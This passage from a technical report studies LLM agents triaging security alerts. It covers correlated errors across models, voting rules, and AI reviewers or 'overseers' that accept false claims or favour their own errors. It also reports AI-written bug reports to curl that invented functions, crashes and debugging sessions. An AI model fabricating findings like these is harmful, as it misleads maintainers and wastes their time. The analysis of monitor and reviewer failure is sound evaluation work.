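Researchers built a scanner that examines functions, the short units that make up a program, without running them. It lists risky operations, such as reading from memory, and the safety checks that protect them. The researchers took 916 pairs of functions from real software, each with a vulnerable version and its fixed counterpart, and asked models to judge whether each function was vulnerable or safe. In some audits, they replaced the scanner's true notes with false ones. They told the model either that the vulnerable version had the safety check it lacked (a false assurance) or that a safety check in the fixed version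 was missing or didn't work (a false alarm). The model always had the code, so it could have found the error by reading it. The study covered eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One model, deepseek-chat, detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms improved its accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing safety check and found it. Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction before testing seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

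Deepseek-chat seems to have been able to spot most of the false assurances, though in its audits it disputed only 28% of them, compared with 80% of false alarms. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the individual false assurance claims and 79% of the false alarm claims. It was still less likely to refute all the false assurances about a function than all the false alarms, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of proving that something is absent.

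Telling models to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but the gain on new functions was small and not statistically significant. Checking the notes in a separate call, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain could have been chance.

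These were invented notes about isolated pieces of C and C++ code, so the percentages don't carry over to alert triage. The direction of the error is still a concern, because a false assurance in a SOC would encourage the agent to close an alert about a real attack. A reputation service that wrongly labels a file clean could have this effect, and so could a SOC's own evidence checks. If a program marks a finding "verified" after confirming only that the log record exists, the next model may treat the whole finding as verified. A label such as "record exists, cause not checked" would be safer.

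### The burden on software maintainers

Unchecked AI findings can waste hours of open-source maintainers' time. The best-documented case is curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, whose founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about it regularly. The project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019. By July 2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

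Much of this work was avoidable. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) dissects one report that named a nonexistent function, described a crash that did not happen and included an invented debugging session. A text search of the source code would have exposed the missing function in seconds, and running the test would have exposed the false crash. Requiring reporters to declare their use of AI was less effective. According to LWN, a Linux news site, people reporting to curl did so for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. The project ended its rewards on 31 January 2026.

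The reports then improved, and the workload grew. *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) reports that 15–16% of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities and that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since spring and that AI reports often came with good test cases. But reports to curl peaked at about ten a day that month, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). From 26 October, the project made all reports of low or medium severity public so that more people could help, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

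Even when a finding comes with a working test case, maintainers must still decide whether the behaviour is a security problem. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with test cases. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and classed three as not bugs at all. For the remaining finding, the AI's proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few were confirmed, but Stenberg also thought the reports used the word far too freely.

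## Is agreement between models good evidence?

A program can confirm that a finding cites real records, but someone still has to judge whether those records amount to an attack. A team can have several models judge this separately and compare their verdicts. If the models tend to miss different attacks, an alert that they all close is much less likely to be an attack than one that only a single model has checked and closed. The extra verdicts cost money but add little evidence if the models tend to miss the same attacks.

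### How often two models miss the same attack

Suppose two models each miss 20% of attacks. If their errors are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks. In practice, errors are usually correlated, if only because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. For two models with the same miss rate p and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share of attacks that both miss is

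p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ at 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so both models miss 12% of attacks, three times the 4% they would both miss if their errors were independent. If one model misses an attack, the other has a 60% chance of missing it too.

Even if a team doesn't know the correlation, the two miss rates limit how often both models miss the same attack. Under the Fréchet bounds, that rate can't be higher than the smaller miss rate or lower than p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For two models that each miss 20%, the bounds are 0% and 20%, so the second model might catch everything the first one missed, or none of it. The lower bound is above zero only when the miss rates add up to more than 100%, as they did for two methods in ALERT-BENCH. Self-Consistency missed 122 of the 225 attack alerts and Chain-of-Verification missed 158. Those misses total 280, which is 55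 more than the number of alerts, so at least 55 alerts must have escaped both.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) converts the overlap into a measure of a second model's value, which is the share of the more accurate model's errors on which the other model disagrees. In the example, disagreement would expose 80% of one model's misses if errors were independent, but only 40% if they had a correlation of 0.5.

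A team has to use known attacks to measure whether agreement between agents is good evidence. Two reasonable agents will agree on most alerts because most alerts are harmless, and two agents that closed every alert without reading it would agree 100% of the time.

### What each voting rule gives up

A team with verdicts from several models on an alert needs a rule for combining them. The rule "escalate if any model objects" lets an attack through only if every model misses it. The rule "escalate only if all agree" sends a harmless alert to an analyst only if every model wrongly flags it. The table applies both rules to 10,000 alerts, 50 of which are attacks. Each model misses 20% of attacks and escalates 5% of harmless alerts.

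| Rule | Correlation of errors | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | – | 10 | 498 |
| Escalate if either objects | 0 | 2 | 970 |
| Escalate if either objects | 0.5 | 6 | 734 |
| Escalate only if both agree | 0 | 18 | 25 |
| Escalate only if both agree | 0.5 | 14 | 261 |

If the models' errors are independent, the "any" rule catches eight more attacks than a single model but adds about 470 false positives, which would take analysts about 235 hours to review at 30 minutes each. The "all" rule nearly eliminates false positives but misses eight more attacks than a single model. The more correlated the errors are, the smaller each rule's benefit and drawback, because the models behave more like a single model.

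A majority vote falls between the two. Three independent models that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 10.4%.

The same trade-off occurs when models look for vulnerabilities in code. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each model caught some vulnerabilities that the others missed, which is a good reason to combine them. But a strict vote discards findings that only one model made. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), an ensemble that required 70% agreement raised fewer false alarms on repaired code but was worse at detecting vulnerabilities than most of the individual models. In *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026), a group of agents wrongly flagged 86 of 102 repaired samples. Weighted voting reduced the false-positive rate from about 85% to 35%, but with it the group caught only 38% of the vulnerable samples, fewer than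 any of the simpler methods in the comparison.

A rule can also give one model more weight than the others. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combined a model that read the source code with two that read diagrams of its structure. The combined system flagged a function if the source-code model flagged it or if both of the others did. The researchers chose this rule over a plain majority because a missed vulnerability does more harm than a false alarm. The same reasoning supports the "any" rule for closing alerts, provided that analysts can handle the extra work.

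### Five models reading the same logs

The best evidence for ensembles in security investigations comes from AuditBench. Anand and colleagues compared the false positives of their five models across all four tasks and found that 350 came from only one or two models, while 19 came from four or more. When the models read raw logs instead of the compact format, only one of 37 false positives came from more than one model. The paper suggests that security teams may be able to reduce false positives by combining models.

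However, the published totals for the triage task make the case look weaker. That task produced 14 of the 19 widely shared false positives, all on the OpTC data, where the models judged 145 harmless chunks of log. If each model had made errors at its own rate, independently of the others, four or more models would have flagged about three of the same harmless chunks. The actual number was 14, nearly five times as many.

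A rule that required four votes out of five would therefore still have flagged 14 harmless chunks. Used alone, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged only 12 harmless chunks and caught all five attacks. The figure of 350 also includes false positives that two related models shared. The two Gemini models flagged 116 and 115 of the 145 chunks, so both must have flagged at least 86 of the same chunks.

Some of the shared false positives may not be mistakes. Anand and colleagues thought four were hard to label without outside context, including one in which a program disabled system integrity checks. If several models flag the same activity, a team may want to recheck the label before counting it as a false positive.

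The researchers did not compare what the models missed, because a model that detects nothing wrong often leaves no output to analyse. We can still set rough limits on how many of the attacker's 19 moves between computers in the OpTC data were missed by all five models. The models found 1, 1, 3, 6 and 7 of the moves. Together they found at most 18, so all five missed at least one. They could have missed as many as 12, if the model that found 7 also found every move the others did.

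### One model following five procedures

Tsegai and colleagues did compare misses. Their five arrangements investigated the same 1,247 alerts, and the verdicts fall into three groups:

| Verdicts of the five arrangements | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts | Share that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All escalated | 32 | 0 | 100% |
| Split | 167 | 143 | 54% |
| All closed | 26 | 879 | 2.9% |

Agreement was informative here. Attacks made up 18% of the sample but only 2.9% of the alerts that all five arrangements closed, compared with 8.2% of the alerts that Direct-Prompt closed on its own.

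Agreement was still less informative than it would have been with independent errors. If each arrangement had missed attacks independently at its own measured rate, all five would have missed about 9 of the 225 attack alerts. In fact, all five missed 26, almost three times as many. All five also caught 32 attack alerts, where independence would predict about 4.

The "any" rule would have caught 199 attack alerts and escalated 143 harmless ones. The "all" rule would have caught only 32 attack alerts and escalated no harmless ones. Direct-Prompt alone caught 134 attack alerts and escalated one harmless one, so adding the other four arrangements under the "any" rule would have caught 65 more attack alerts and escalated 142 more harmless ones. Many teams would accept that trade, though they would also have to pay for five investigations of every alert.

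All five arrangements ran on GPT-4.1 and differed only in procedure, so a team can't use the results to predict how GPT-4.1's errors would overlap with those of another company's model. The results show that one model can reach quite different verdicts under different procedures.

Repeating the same procedure was less useful. Self-Consistency, which took the majority verdict of three ReAct investigations, missed 122 attack alerts, while the published rates imply that a single ReAct investigation missed 116. The difference is small and could be chance, but there is no sign that voting helped, even with three times as many investigations.

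Another experiment by Tsegai and colleagues kept the procedure fixed and changed the model. When AIDA investigated the subset of 300 alerts with each model, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B, which come from different companies, disagreed on only two. Each missed four of the 54 attack alerts, and the totals imply that they shared at least three of those misses. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared 0.3 misses on average. Some of the shared misses may have been unavoidable, because a few attack alerts in the full sample came from log lines that also appeared in harmless activity.

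Gemma 4 31B missed none of the 54, so a different model can sometimes catch what another misses, but it also raised 31 false alarms. Adding GPT-4.1 to Gemma under the "any" rule therefore could not have caught more attacks. These samples are small and come from one recorded attack, but they suggest that a team shouldn't expect much from a second model just because another company made it. The team may gain more by having the second model run different searches.

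### Evidence from outside security

The largest studies of shared errors were done outside security. They cover far more models and questions than AuditBench or ALERT-BENCH, and most of them give reason to doubt that agreement between models is good evidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A team that picks the two best models available may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

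The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to triage, because when the only choices are to close or escalate, two models that are both wrong about an alert always give the same wrong answer. The rate that matters in a SOC is how often both models are wrong about the same alert.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a sensible choice for someone who had no idea which model was best, but a SOC that has tested its models on past alerts should have some idea.

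Adding more models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The effective number of independent votes is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters would have achieved 99.99%.

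Pairwise correlations can also understate the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that these correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. A vote can't be right on a question that every voter gets wrong, so the rate of total failure limits how accurate any voting rule can be. In ALERT-BENCH, all five arrangements missed 26 of the same alerts, so no vote among them could catch more than 88% of attacks.

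The study by Gorbett and colleagues comes closest to testing one AI checking another. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true and counted how often two models, acting as overseers, accepted the same false claim. On simple factual statements, less than 3% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On three harder datasets, the figure was between 8% and 37%.

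The same study also tested the common advice to pair models from different families, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both overseers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The gain was small because about half the overlap came from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which depends only on how often each overseer is wrong. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better overseer's errors. Individual pairs jointly accepted anywhere from 0.5% to 29% of the false claims, so a team learns much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

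Testing a pair of models normally requires cases with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. A tester asks both models, in separate questions, about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody has checked which claim is true. A SOC could do this with claims such as "this login came from inside the office network" and "this login came from outside the office network". The method finds only contradictions, so it can't distinguish correct agreement from cases where both models consistently accept the wrong claim.

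### Using disagreement to decide what to recheck

In ALERT-BENCH, the models' verdicts split on 310 alerts, about a quarter of the sample, and 167 of those alerts were about the attack. A team that rechecked only the split cases would have had a chance to catch all 167. A split doesn't show which verdict is right, so settling it by majority would waste much of its value. A split is better treated as a reason to run another search, ideally one whose results would differ depending on which model is right.

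Taking a second look at split verdicts would find fewer attacks per alert in a typical SOC, where attacks are much rarer. If the same rates held for 10,000 alerts with 50 attacks, about 1,430 alerts would receive split verdicts, and only 37 of those would be attacks. Attacks would still be about five times as common in that group as in the whole queue, but a team would probably need to automate the second look or limit it to its most important systems.

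Unanimous closures are harder to deal with because nothing distinguishes the wrong ones from the correct ones. For one alert in the second recorded attack, AIDA's search found only the alert itself, and all three of its reasoning agents wrongly agreed to close it. They agreed because they were all looking at the same incomplete evidence. Ten more models reading that evidence might well have agreed too, but their agreement would not have been evidence about the attacker's other requests, which none of them had seen.

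When agents fail to retrieve evidence, it is often available. Of the 26 attack alerts that all five arrangements missed, AIDA escalated 23 using the same model and search tools. A team should therefore compare the searches behind two verdicts before counting them as separate support for closing an alert. If the second model read only what the first had collected, its agreement supports the first model's interpretation of those records but is not evidence that the search was thorough enough.

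## How should one model review another's verdict?

A reviewer receives the first model's verdict, which a model that only votes on an alert doesn't need. The reviewer can then flag a verdict that the evidence doesn't support or a search that the first model should have run. In tests on security alerts, review made results worse when a model reread its own investigation in the same conversation. It worked better when a separate model call received only the verdict and the evidence, but even then it removed false alarms without catching any attacks the first model had missed.

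### Review in the same conversation

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, two of the five arrangements in ALERT-BENCH, end with a review. In both, the review continues the conversation that produced the decision, so all the model's earlier reasoning is still in its context.

Tsegai and colleagues compared the decisions before and after review. Self-Refine changed 95 of them, repairing 16 wrong decisions and breaking 79 correct ones. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, repairing 25 and breaking 132. The published scores imply these totals:

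| | Attack alerts escalated, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine before review | 116 | 8 |
| Self-Refine after review | 110 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification before review | 121 | 16 |
| Chain-of-Verification after review | 67 | 69 |

Both reviews left the agent catching fewer attacks and raising more false alarms. Of Self-Refine's 95 changes, 73 turned a closure into an escalation, but at most 16 of those 73 alerts were attacks. With Chain-of-Verification, the agent escalated almost the same number of alerts as before, but the share of them that were attacks fell from 88% to 49%.

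The reviews rarely used new evidence. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent retrieved no new record and came to a different conclusion from the same evidence. About nine in ten decisions were correct before the review, so a review that changed decisions at random would have made nine or ten correct decisions wrong for each wrong one it corrected. These two reviews made about five wrong for each one they corrected. That is better than chance, but a review is only worth having if it corrects more decisions than it makes wrong.

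### How AIDA separates the roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid these faults. It has three roles for a language model, which we can call the investigator, the challenger and the judge, plus an ordinary program that runs the searches. They share a ledger, a record to which they can add entries but in which they can't change old ones. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The investigator reads the alert and asks for a search. The program runs it in the SIEM and writes the result in the ledger, marking whether the search returned records, matched nothing or failed. The investigator can ask for up to five searches in a round.
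2. The investigator commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it. If it has used all five searches, it must give its verdict on the next turn.
3. The challenger receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning. It checks that the investigator's claims appear in the ledger. It can then point to evidence that contradicts the verdict, name missing evidence that might change it, or largely agree. It can't run searches itself.
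4. The judge reads the verdict, the challenge and the evidence. It either makes the final decision or orders another round and specifies what the investigator should look for. After three rounds, it has to decide.

The judge applies a stricter standard to closing an alert than to escalating it. It can escalate an alert if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can close an alert only if it has evidence of an innocent explanation or the investigation was complete enough to justify stopping. A search that found nothing isn't enough by itself to close an alert.

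The investigator commits to a verdict first, so the challenger has a fixed claim to test. Because the challenger doesn't see the investigator's reasoning, it has to work from the records without a persuasive interpretation of them. The ledger also lets an analyst see later what evidence the system had when it reached each verdict.

### A reversed verdict on a mail login

One alert in the test came from a rule that fires on every successful login to the mail server. A user had logged in from an address inside the organisation's network. The investigator found seven logins to that account within three minutes, which it judged too fast for a person. It concluded that a script was using the account and classified the alert as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95.

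The challenger objected strongly, rating its challenge at 0.85. The ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The investigator had also linked the alert to a catalogued attack technique, the use of valid accounts, but that description fits every successful login. The judge agreed and closed the alert because it found no concrete evidence of an attack and considered the search of the account's recent activity complete enough.

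The judge was right, but no record confirmed that a mail program had made the connections. An intruder already inside the network with a stolen password could have left the same seven logins. The challenger usefully exposed a weak argument for escalating, but the example is little evidence that the system would recognise a stolen password.

### Where AIDA's gains came from

On all 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 score of 0.958 and missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. Direct-Prompt, the best of the simpler arrangements, scored 0.744. AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were attacks. It took 12.7 seconds per alert and cost about $0.11, compared with less than $0.02 for Direct-Prompt.

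The reviewers contributed little to catching attacks. The judge overturned the investigator on 31 alerts, all of them harmless ones that the investigator had wanted to escalate. So the investigator had already recognised every attack alert that AIDA caught, and the judge corrected none of the seven misses. With GPT-4.1, the judge also never ordered a second round, which was the part of the design most likely to catch a missed attack.

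Removing false alarms still saves analysts time. The 31 reversals cut the number of escalated harmless alerts from 43 to 12. If those rates held for 10,000 alerts, including 50 attacks, the judge would spare analysts about 300 investigations, or about 150 hours at 30 minutes each.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran versions of AIDA with roles removed on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attacks. The counts below follow from their published scores. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and the number of tokens largely determines the cost.

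| Roles | Attack alerts caught, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full system used more than five times as many tokens as the investigator alone, caught the same number of attack alerts and avoided four false alarms. The difference in F1 was 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.093, so it could be due to chance. The version without the challenger caught two more attack alerts than the full system with less than half the tokens. A team that worries most about misses might prefer that version, although a difference of two alerts is too small to settle the choice.

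The judge's contribution is better supported. F1 fell significantly when the challenger made the final decision instead. The reason is unclear, because in the full run the judge upheld the verdict whenever the challenge had a strength of 0.2 or less and overturned it whenever the strength was 0.8 or more. No challenge had a strength in between, so a fixed cut-off would have made the same 1,247 decisions. Perhaps a model raises better objections when it doesn't also have to decide the case.

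If the investigator alone does so well, its instructions probably explain much of AIDA's advantage over the simpler arrangements. They tell it that wrongly closing an alert is much worse than wrongly escalating one, that it should try other search terms when a search finds little, and that the alert's own text may be the only sign of a scan. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the simpler arrangements made about the same number before either decision. AIDA had a search come back empty in only 10 of the 225 attack investigations, compared with at least 97 for each of the others. Four of those ten investigations missed the attack, so empty searches were still a warning sign. Better instructions are much cheaper than extra reviewers, so a team could reasonably try them first.

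However, those instructions suit this test unusually well. Two detection rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have scored an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's, without reading any logs. It would be useless in most organisations, where such errors are routine. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded attack.

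Results from a second recorded attack, with the instructions unchanged, are somewhat reassuring. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. The judge correctly overturned the investigator on seven harmless mail logins. AIDA missed one attack alert, which all three roles wrongly agreed to close.

The choice of model mattered more than the number of reviewers. Across five open-weight models, F1 on the 300 alerts ranged from 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B, and two much larger models scored only 0.656 and 0.717. Extra rounds didn't reliably help. With GPT-OSS 120B, they corrected seven verdicts and made none wrong, but with Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 and made 33 wrong.

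### Designs from working SOCs

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the investigation among several agents. One agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven workflows, which cover events such as changes to login credentials or logins from distant places. A specialised agent then runs the checks for that workflow, such as looking for two logins more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. A final agent compares the results and writes the report, and it must escalate the alert if any workflow requires it.

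Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations collected from working SOCs. Compared with a single agent that had the same tools, it raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78. It also used 5.7 times as many tokens, and the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, which is surprising for a system that escalates an alert if any workflow flags it. Giving each agent a narrower task may have made it more accurate. But they say they computed this rate on alerts that the system had judged not to need action, so it may not measure false alarms in the usual sense.

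The paper gives no miss rate. It also gives no results with any of the agents removed, so we can't tell whether the gain came from the specialised checks, the final comparison or just the additional computation. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, which helped build the system.

Slack's system includes a Critic agent that can check how other agents investigated. Expert agents search the company's data and cite the tool calls behind their findings. The Critic opens those calls, reads the search terms and results, and can look up how each tool should work. In an example from Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (April 2026), the Critic noted that one agent had missed relevant activity because it used the wrong field name and searched the wrong path. A reviewer that saw only an empty result could not have found that mistake. In an earlier case, an expert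 agent had judged that a program handled its credentials securely, and Slack credits the Critic with noticing that one was exposed in a command line.

The Critic runs on a stronger model than the experts. Out of 170,000 findings, it rated just over a quarter below "plausible", including 15.4% that it judged to have no evidence or to misread it. Slack published these ratings without a comparison against correct answers, so they measure how often the two models differed but not how often the Critic was right.

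### Does a fresh session help?

AIDA changed several things at once, including the instructions, the searches and what the reviewer could see. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tried to isolate the effect of reviewing in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the original conversation or in a fresh session that contained only the finished text.

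A review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 0.286, while a second review in the original conversation had 0.217, a statistically significant difference. But a single review in the original conversation scored 0.271, which was not significantly worse than the fresh session. This is a good reason not to ask for a second review in the same conversation, but it doesn't establish that a fresh session is better than a single self-review.

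Even that result depends on Song's decision to exclude one run of self-reviews. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them. With the run included, the fresh session would also have been significantly better than a single self-review.

### Does a different model help?

No published security test isolates the benefit of using a different model as the reviewer. Tsegai and colleagues used one model for every role in each run of AIDA, CORTEX's results include no comparison of reviewer models, and Slack hasn't reported how its Critic would perform if it ran on the same model as the experts. The evidence for having one company's model check another's comes from other tasks.

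In October, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested three outside reviewers on the same 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4, the strongest, scored an F1 of 0.321 when given the same instructions as Claude in a fresh session, which was not significantly better than Claude's 0.286. Combining the two models looked more promising, as one review by each found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

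However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Of the 145 errors with complete results, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. So the mixed pair may have done better than two Claude reviews mostly because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model.

Each headline figure is also the highest result from different combinations of runs, which ranged from 45% to 57% of the errors found for the mixed pair and from 30% to 43% for the Claude pair. Song reused the earlier Claude reviews, which have no raw model output to check. The automatic scoring could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. It also compared each review with answers in Korean, although many of the Claude reviews were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. When Song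 repeated the comparison on another public dataset, the mixed pair gained only half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from no gain.

About 9% of outside reviewers' false positives came from missing information, most often when they marked a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A SOC could expect the same error from a reviewer trained before a piece of software was released.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers and how convincing each wrong answer was, the researchers found that all six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5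 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 70–90% of its own.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with similar findings, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, mostly in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. It measured the gain from review as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers its reviewer accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. Models gained least from reviewing themselves and most from reviewers in other model families. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers from models that tended to write solutions similar to their own.

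The gains were larger for mathematics and logic than for questions of knowledge. A reviewer can check a completed Sudoku much faster than it could solve one, but it can check a fact only if it has the relevant information. Reviewing an alert is probably closer to checking a fact, because a reviewer without information about the students' network tunnels can't judge the alert any better than the investigator could.

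A different model can also be a poor reviewer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a test in which ten current models reviewed their own and one another's code. Each reviewer saw 1,090 pairs, each containing one wrong and one correct piece of work for the same request. Seven reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong work. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct work. The best reviewer told the two apart in only 19% of the pairs. These were coding tasks, and the reviewers might have done better with more information, but the results are a reason not to assume that a newer or different model will be a competent reviewer.

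### Giving the reviewer something to test

Asking a reviewer to solve the problem again often reproduces the mistake. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer from the model and had it re-examine the image, it gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Turning the disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image worked better. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either answer, and its observation was used to accept or reject the original answer. An early version caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the correct ones. The finished method accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best alternative that hid the original answer.

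The same idea would suit the failed web request that ALERT-BENCH agents kept closing. The reviewer could have a program count how many other missing pages the same network address had requested that hour. A count in the hundreds would rule out an isolated mistake, whichever model had proposed that explanation. Nobody has measured how many missed attacks this would catch in a SOC.

The software around the reviewer also needs checking. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small trial in which models from two companies reviewed each other's coding work and raised at least one substantial problem in 8 of 20 cases. An audit during the work found that the system could count a review as successful if the reviewer replied, even if it had received only part of the material. In a SOC, a reviewer could likewise approve a closure without receiving the log record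 that contradicted it. Ordinary code can prevent this by confirming that the reviewer received every record cited in the finding.

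## When can a confidence score decide whether an alert is closed?

A security team can use an AI agent's confidence score to close alerts without human review only if it has tested the score on thousands of past alerts with known outcomes, and only while new alerts resemble the old ones. Many products attach a confidence score to each verdict, but a threshold of, say, 95% for closing alerts the agent calls harmless is far too low if missing an attack is much worse than reviewing an alert. The confidence that language models state is also a poor guide to which of their verdicts are right.

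### Where the numbers come from

Vendors and researchers use "confidence" for at least four kinds of number:

| Kind of score | How software gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a figure with its verdict, or when asked afterwards | The model may write a high figure whether or not it is right |
| Token probability | Software reads the probability that the model gave to the word of its verdict | Many providers don't reveal it |
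| Agreement | The agent repeats the investigation, and the score is the share of runs that reach the same verdict | Every run may make the same mistake |
| Fitted score | A formula turns another score into a probability, using past alerts with known outcomes | New alerts may not resemble the past ones |

A model computes a probability for every token it could write next. If it must answer with one word, "close" or "escalate", the probability of that word measures how strongly the model favours that verdict. The probability likely means much less when the verdict comes at the end of a long report, because a model that has just written three paragraphs in favour of closing an alert will almost certainly write "close" next, even if the argument was bad. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that for many widely used models, the confidence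 a model states is the only measure available.

Fitting replaces a confidence score with the accuracy the team has observed at that score. If an agent has given 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and 88 were right, the fitted score for its next verdict at 95% is 88%.

A confidence score does not measure how serious an alert is. In Tsegai and colleagues' example of a mail login, the detection rule had a severity of 3 out of 15. The investigator wrongly classified the login as an attack with 95% confidence, and the judge correctly classified it as harmless with 90% confidence. The severity comes from the rule, and would have been the same for a login with a stolen password. A team can use severity to estimate how much harm a missed attack would do, but not how likely a miss is.

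A confidence score also doesn't show whether the agent searched enough, because an agent can be as sure of its verdict after a poor search as after a thorough one. AIDA's judge considers how complete the investigation was and does not use the confidence scores as thresholds. A team could do something similar with an ordinary program that keeps an alert open if a required search failed or never ran, whatever the score.

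### Measuring calibration

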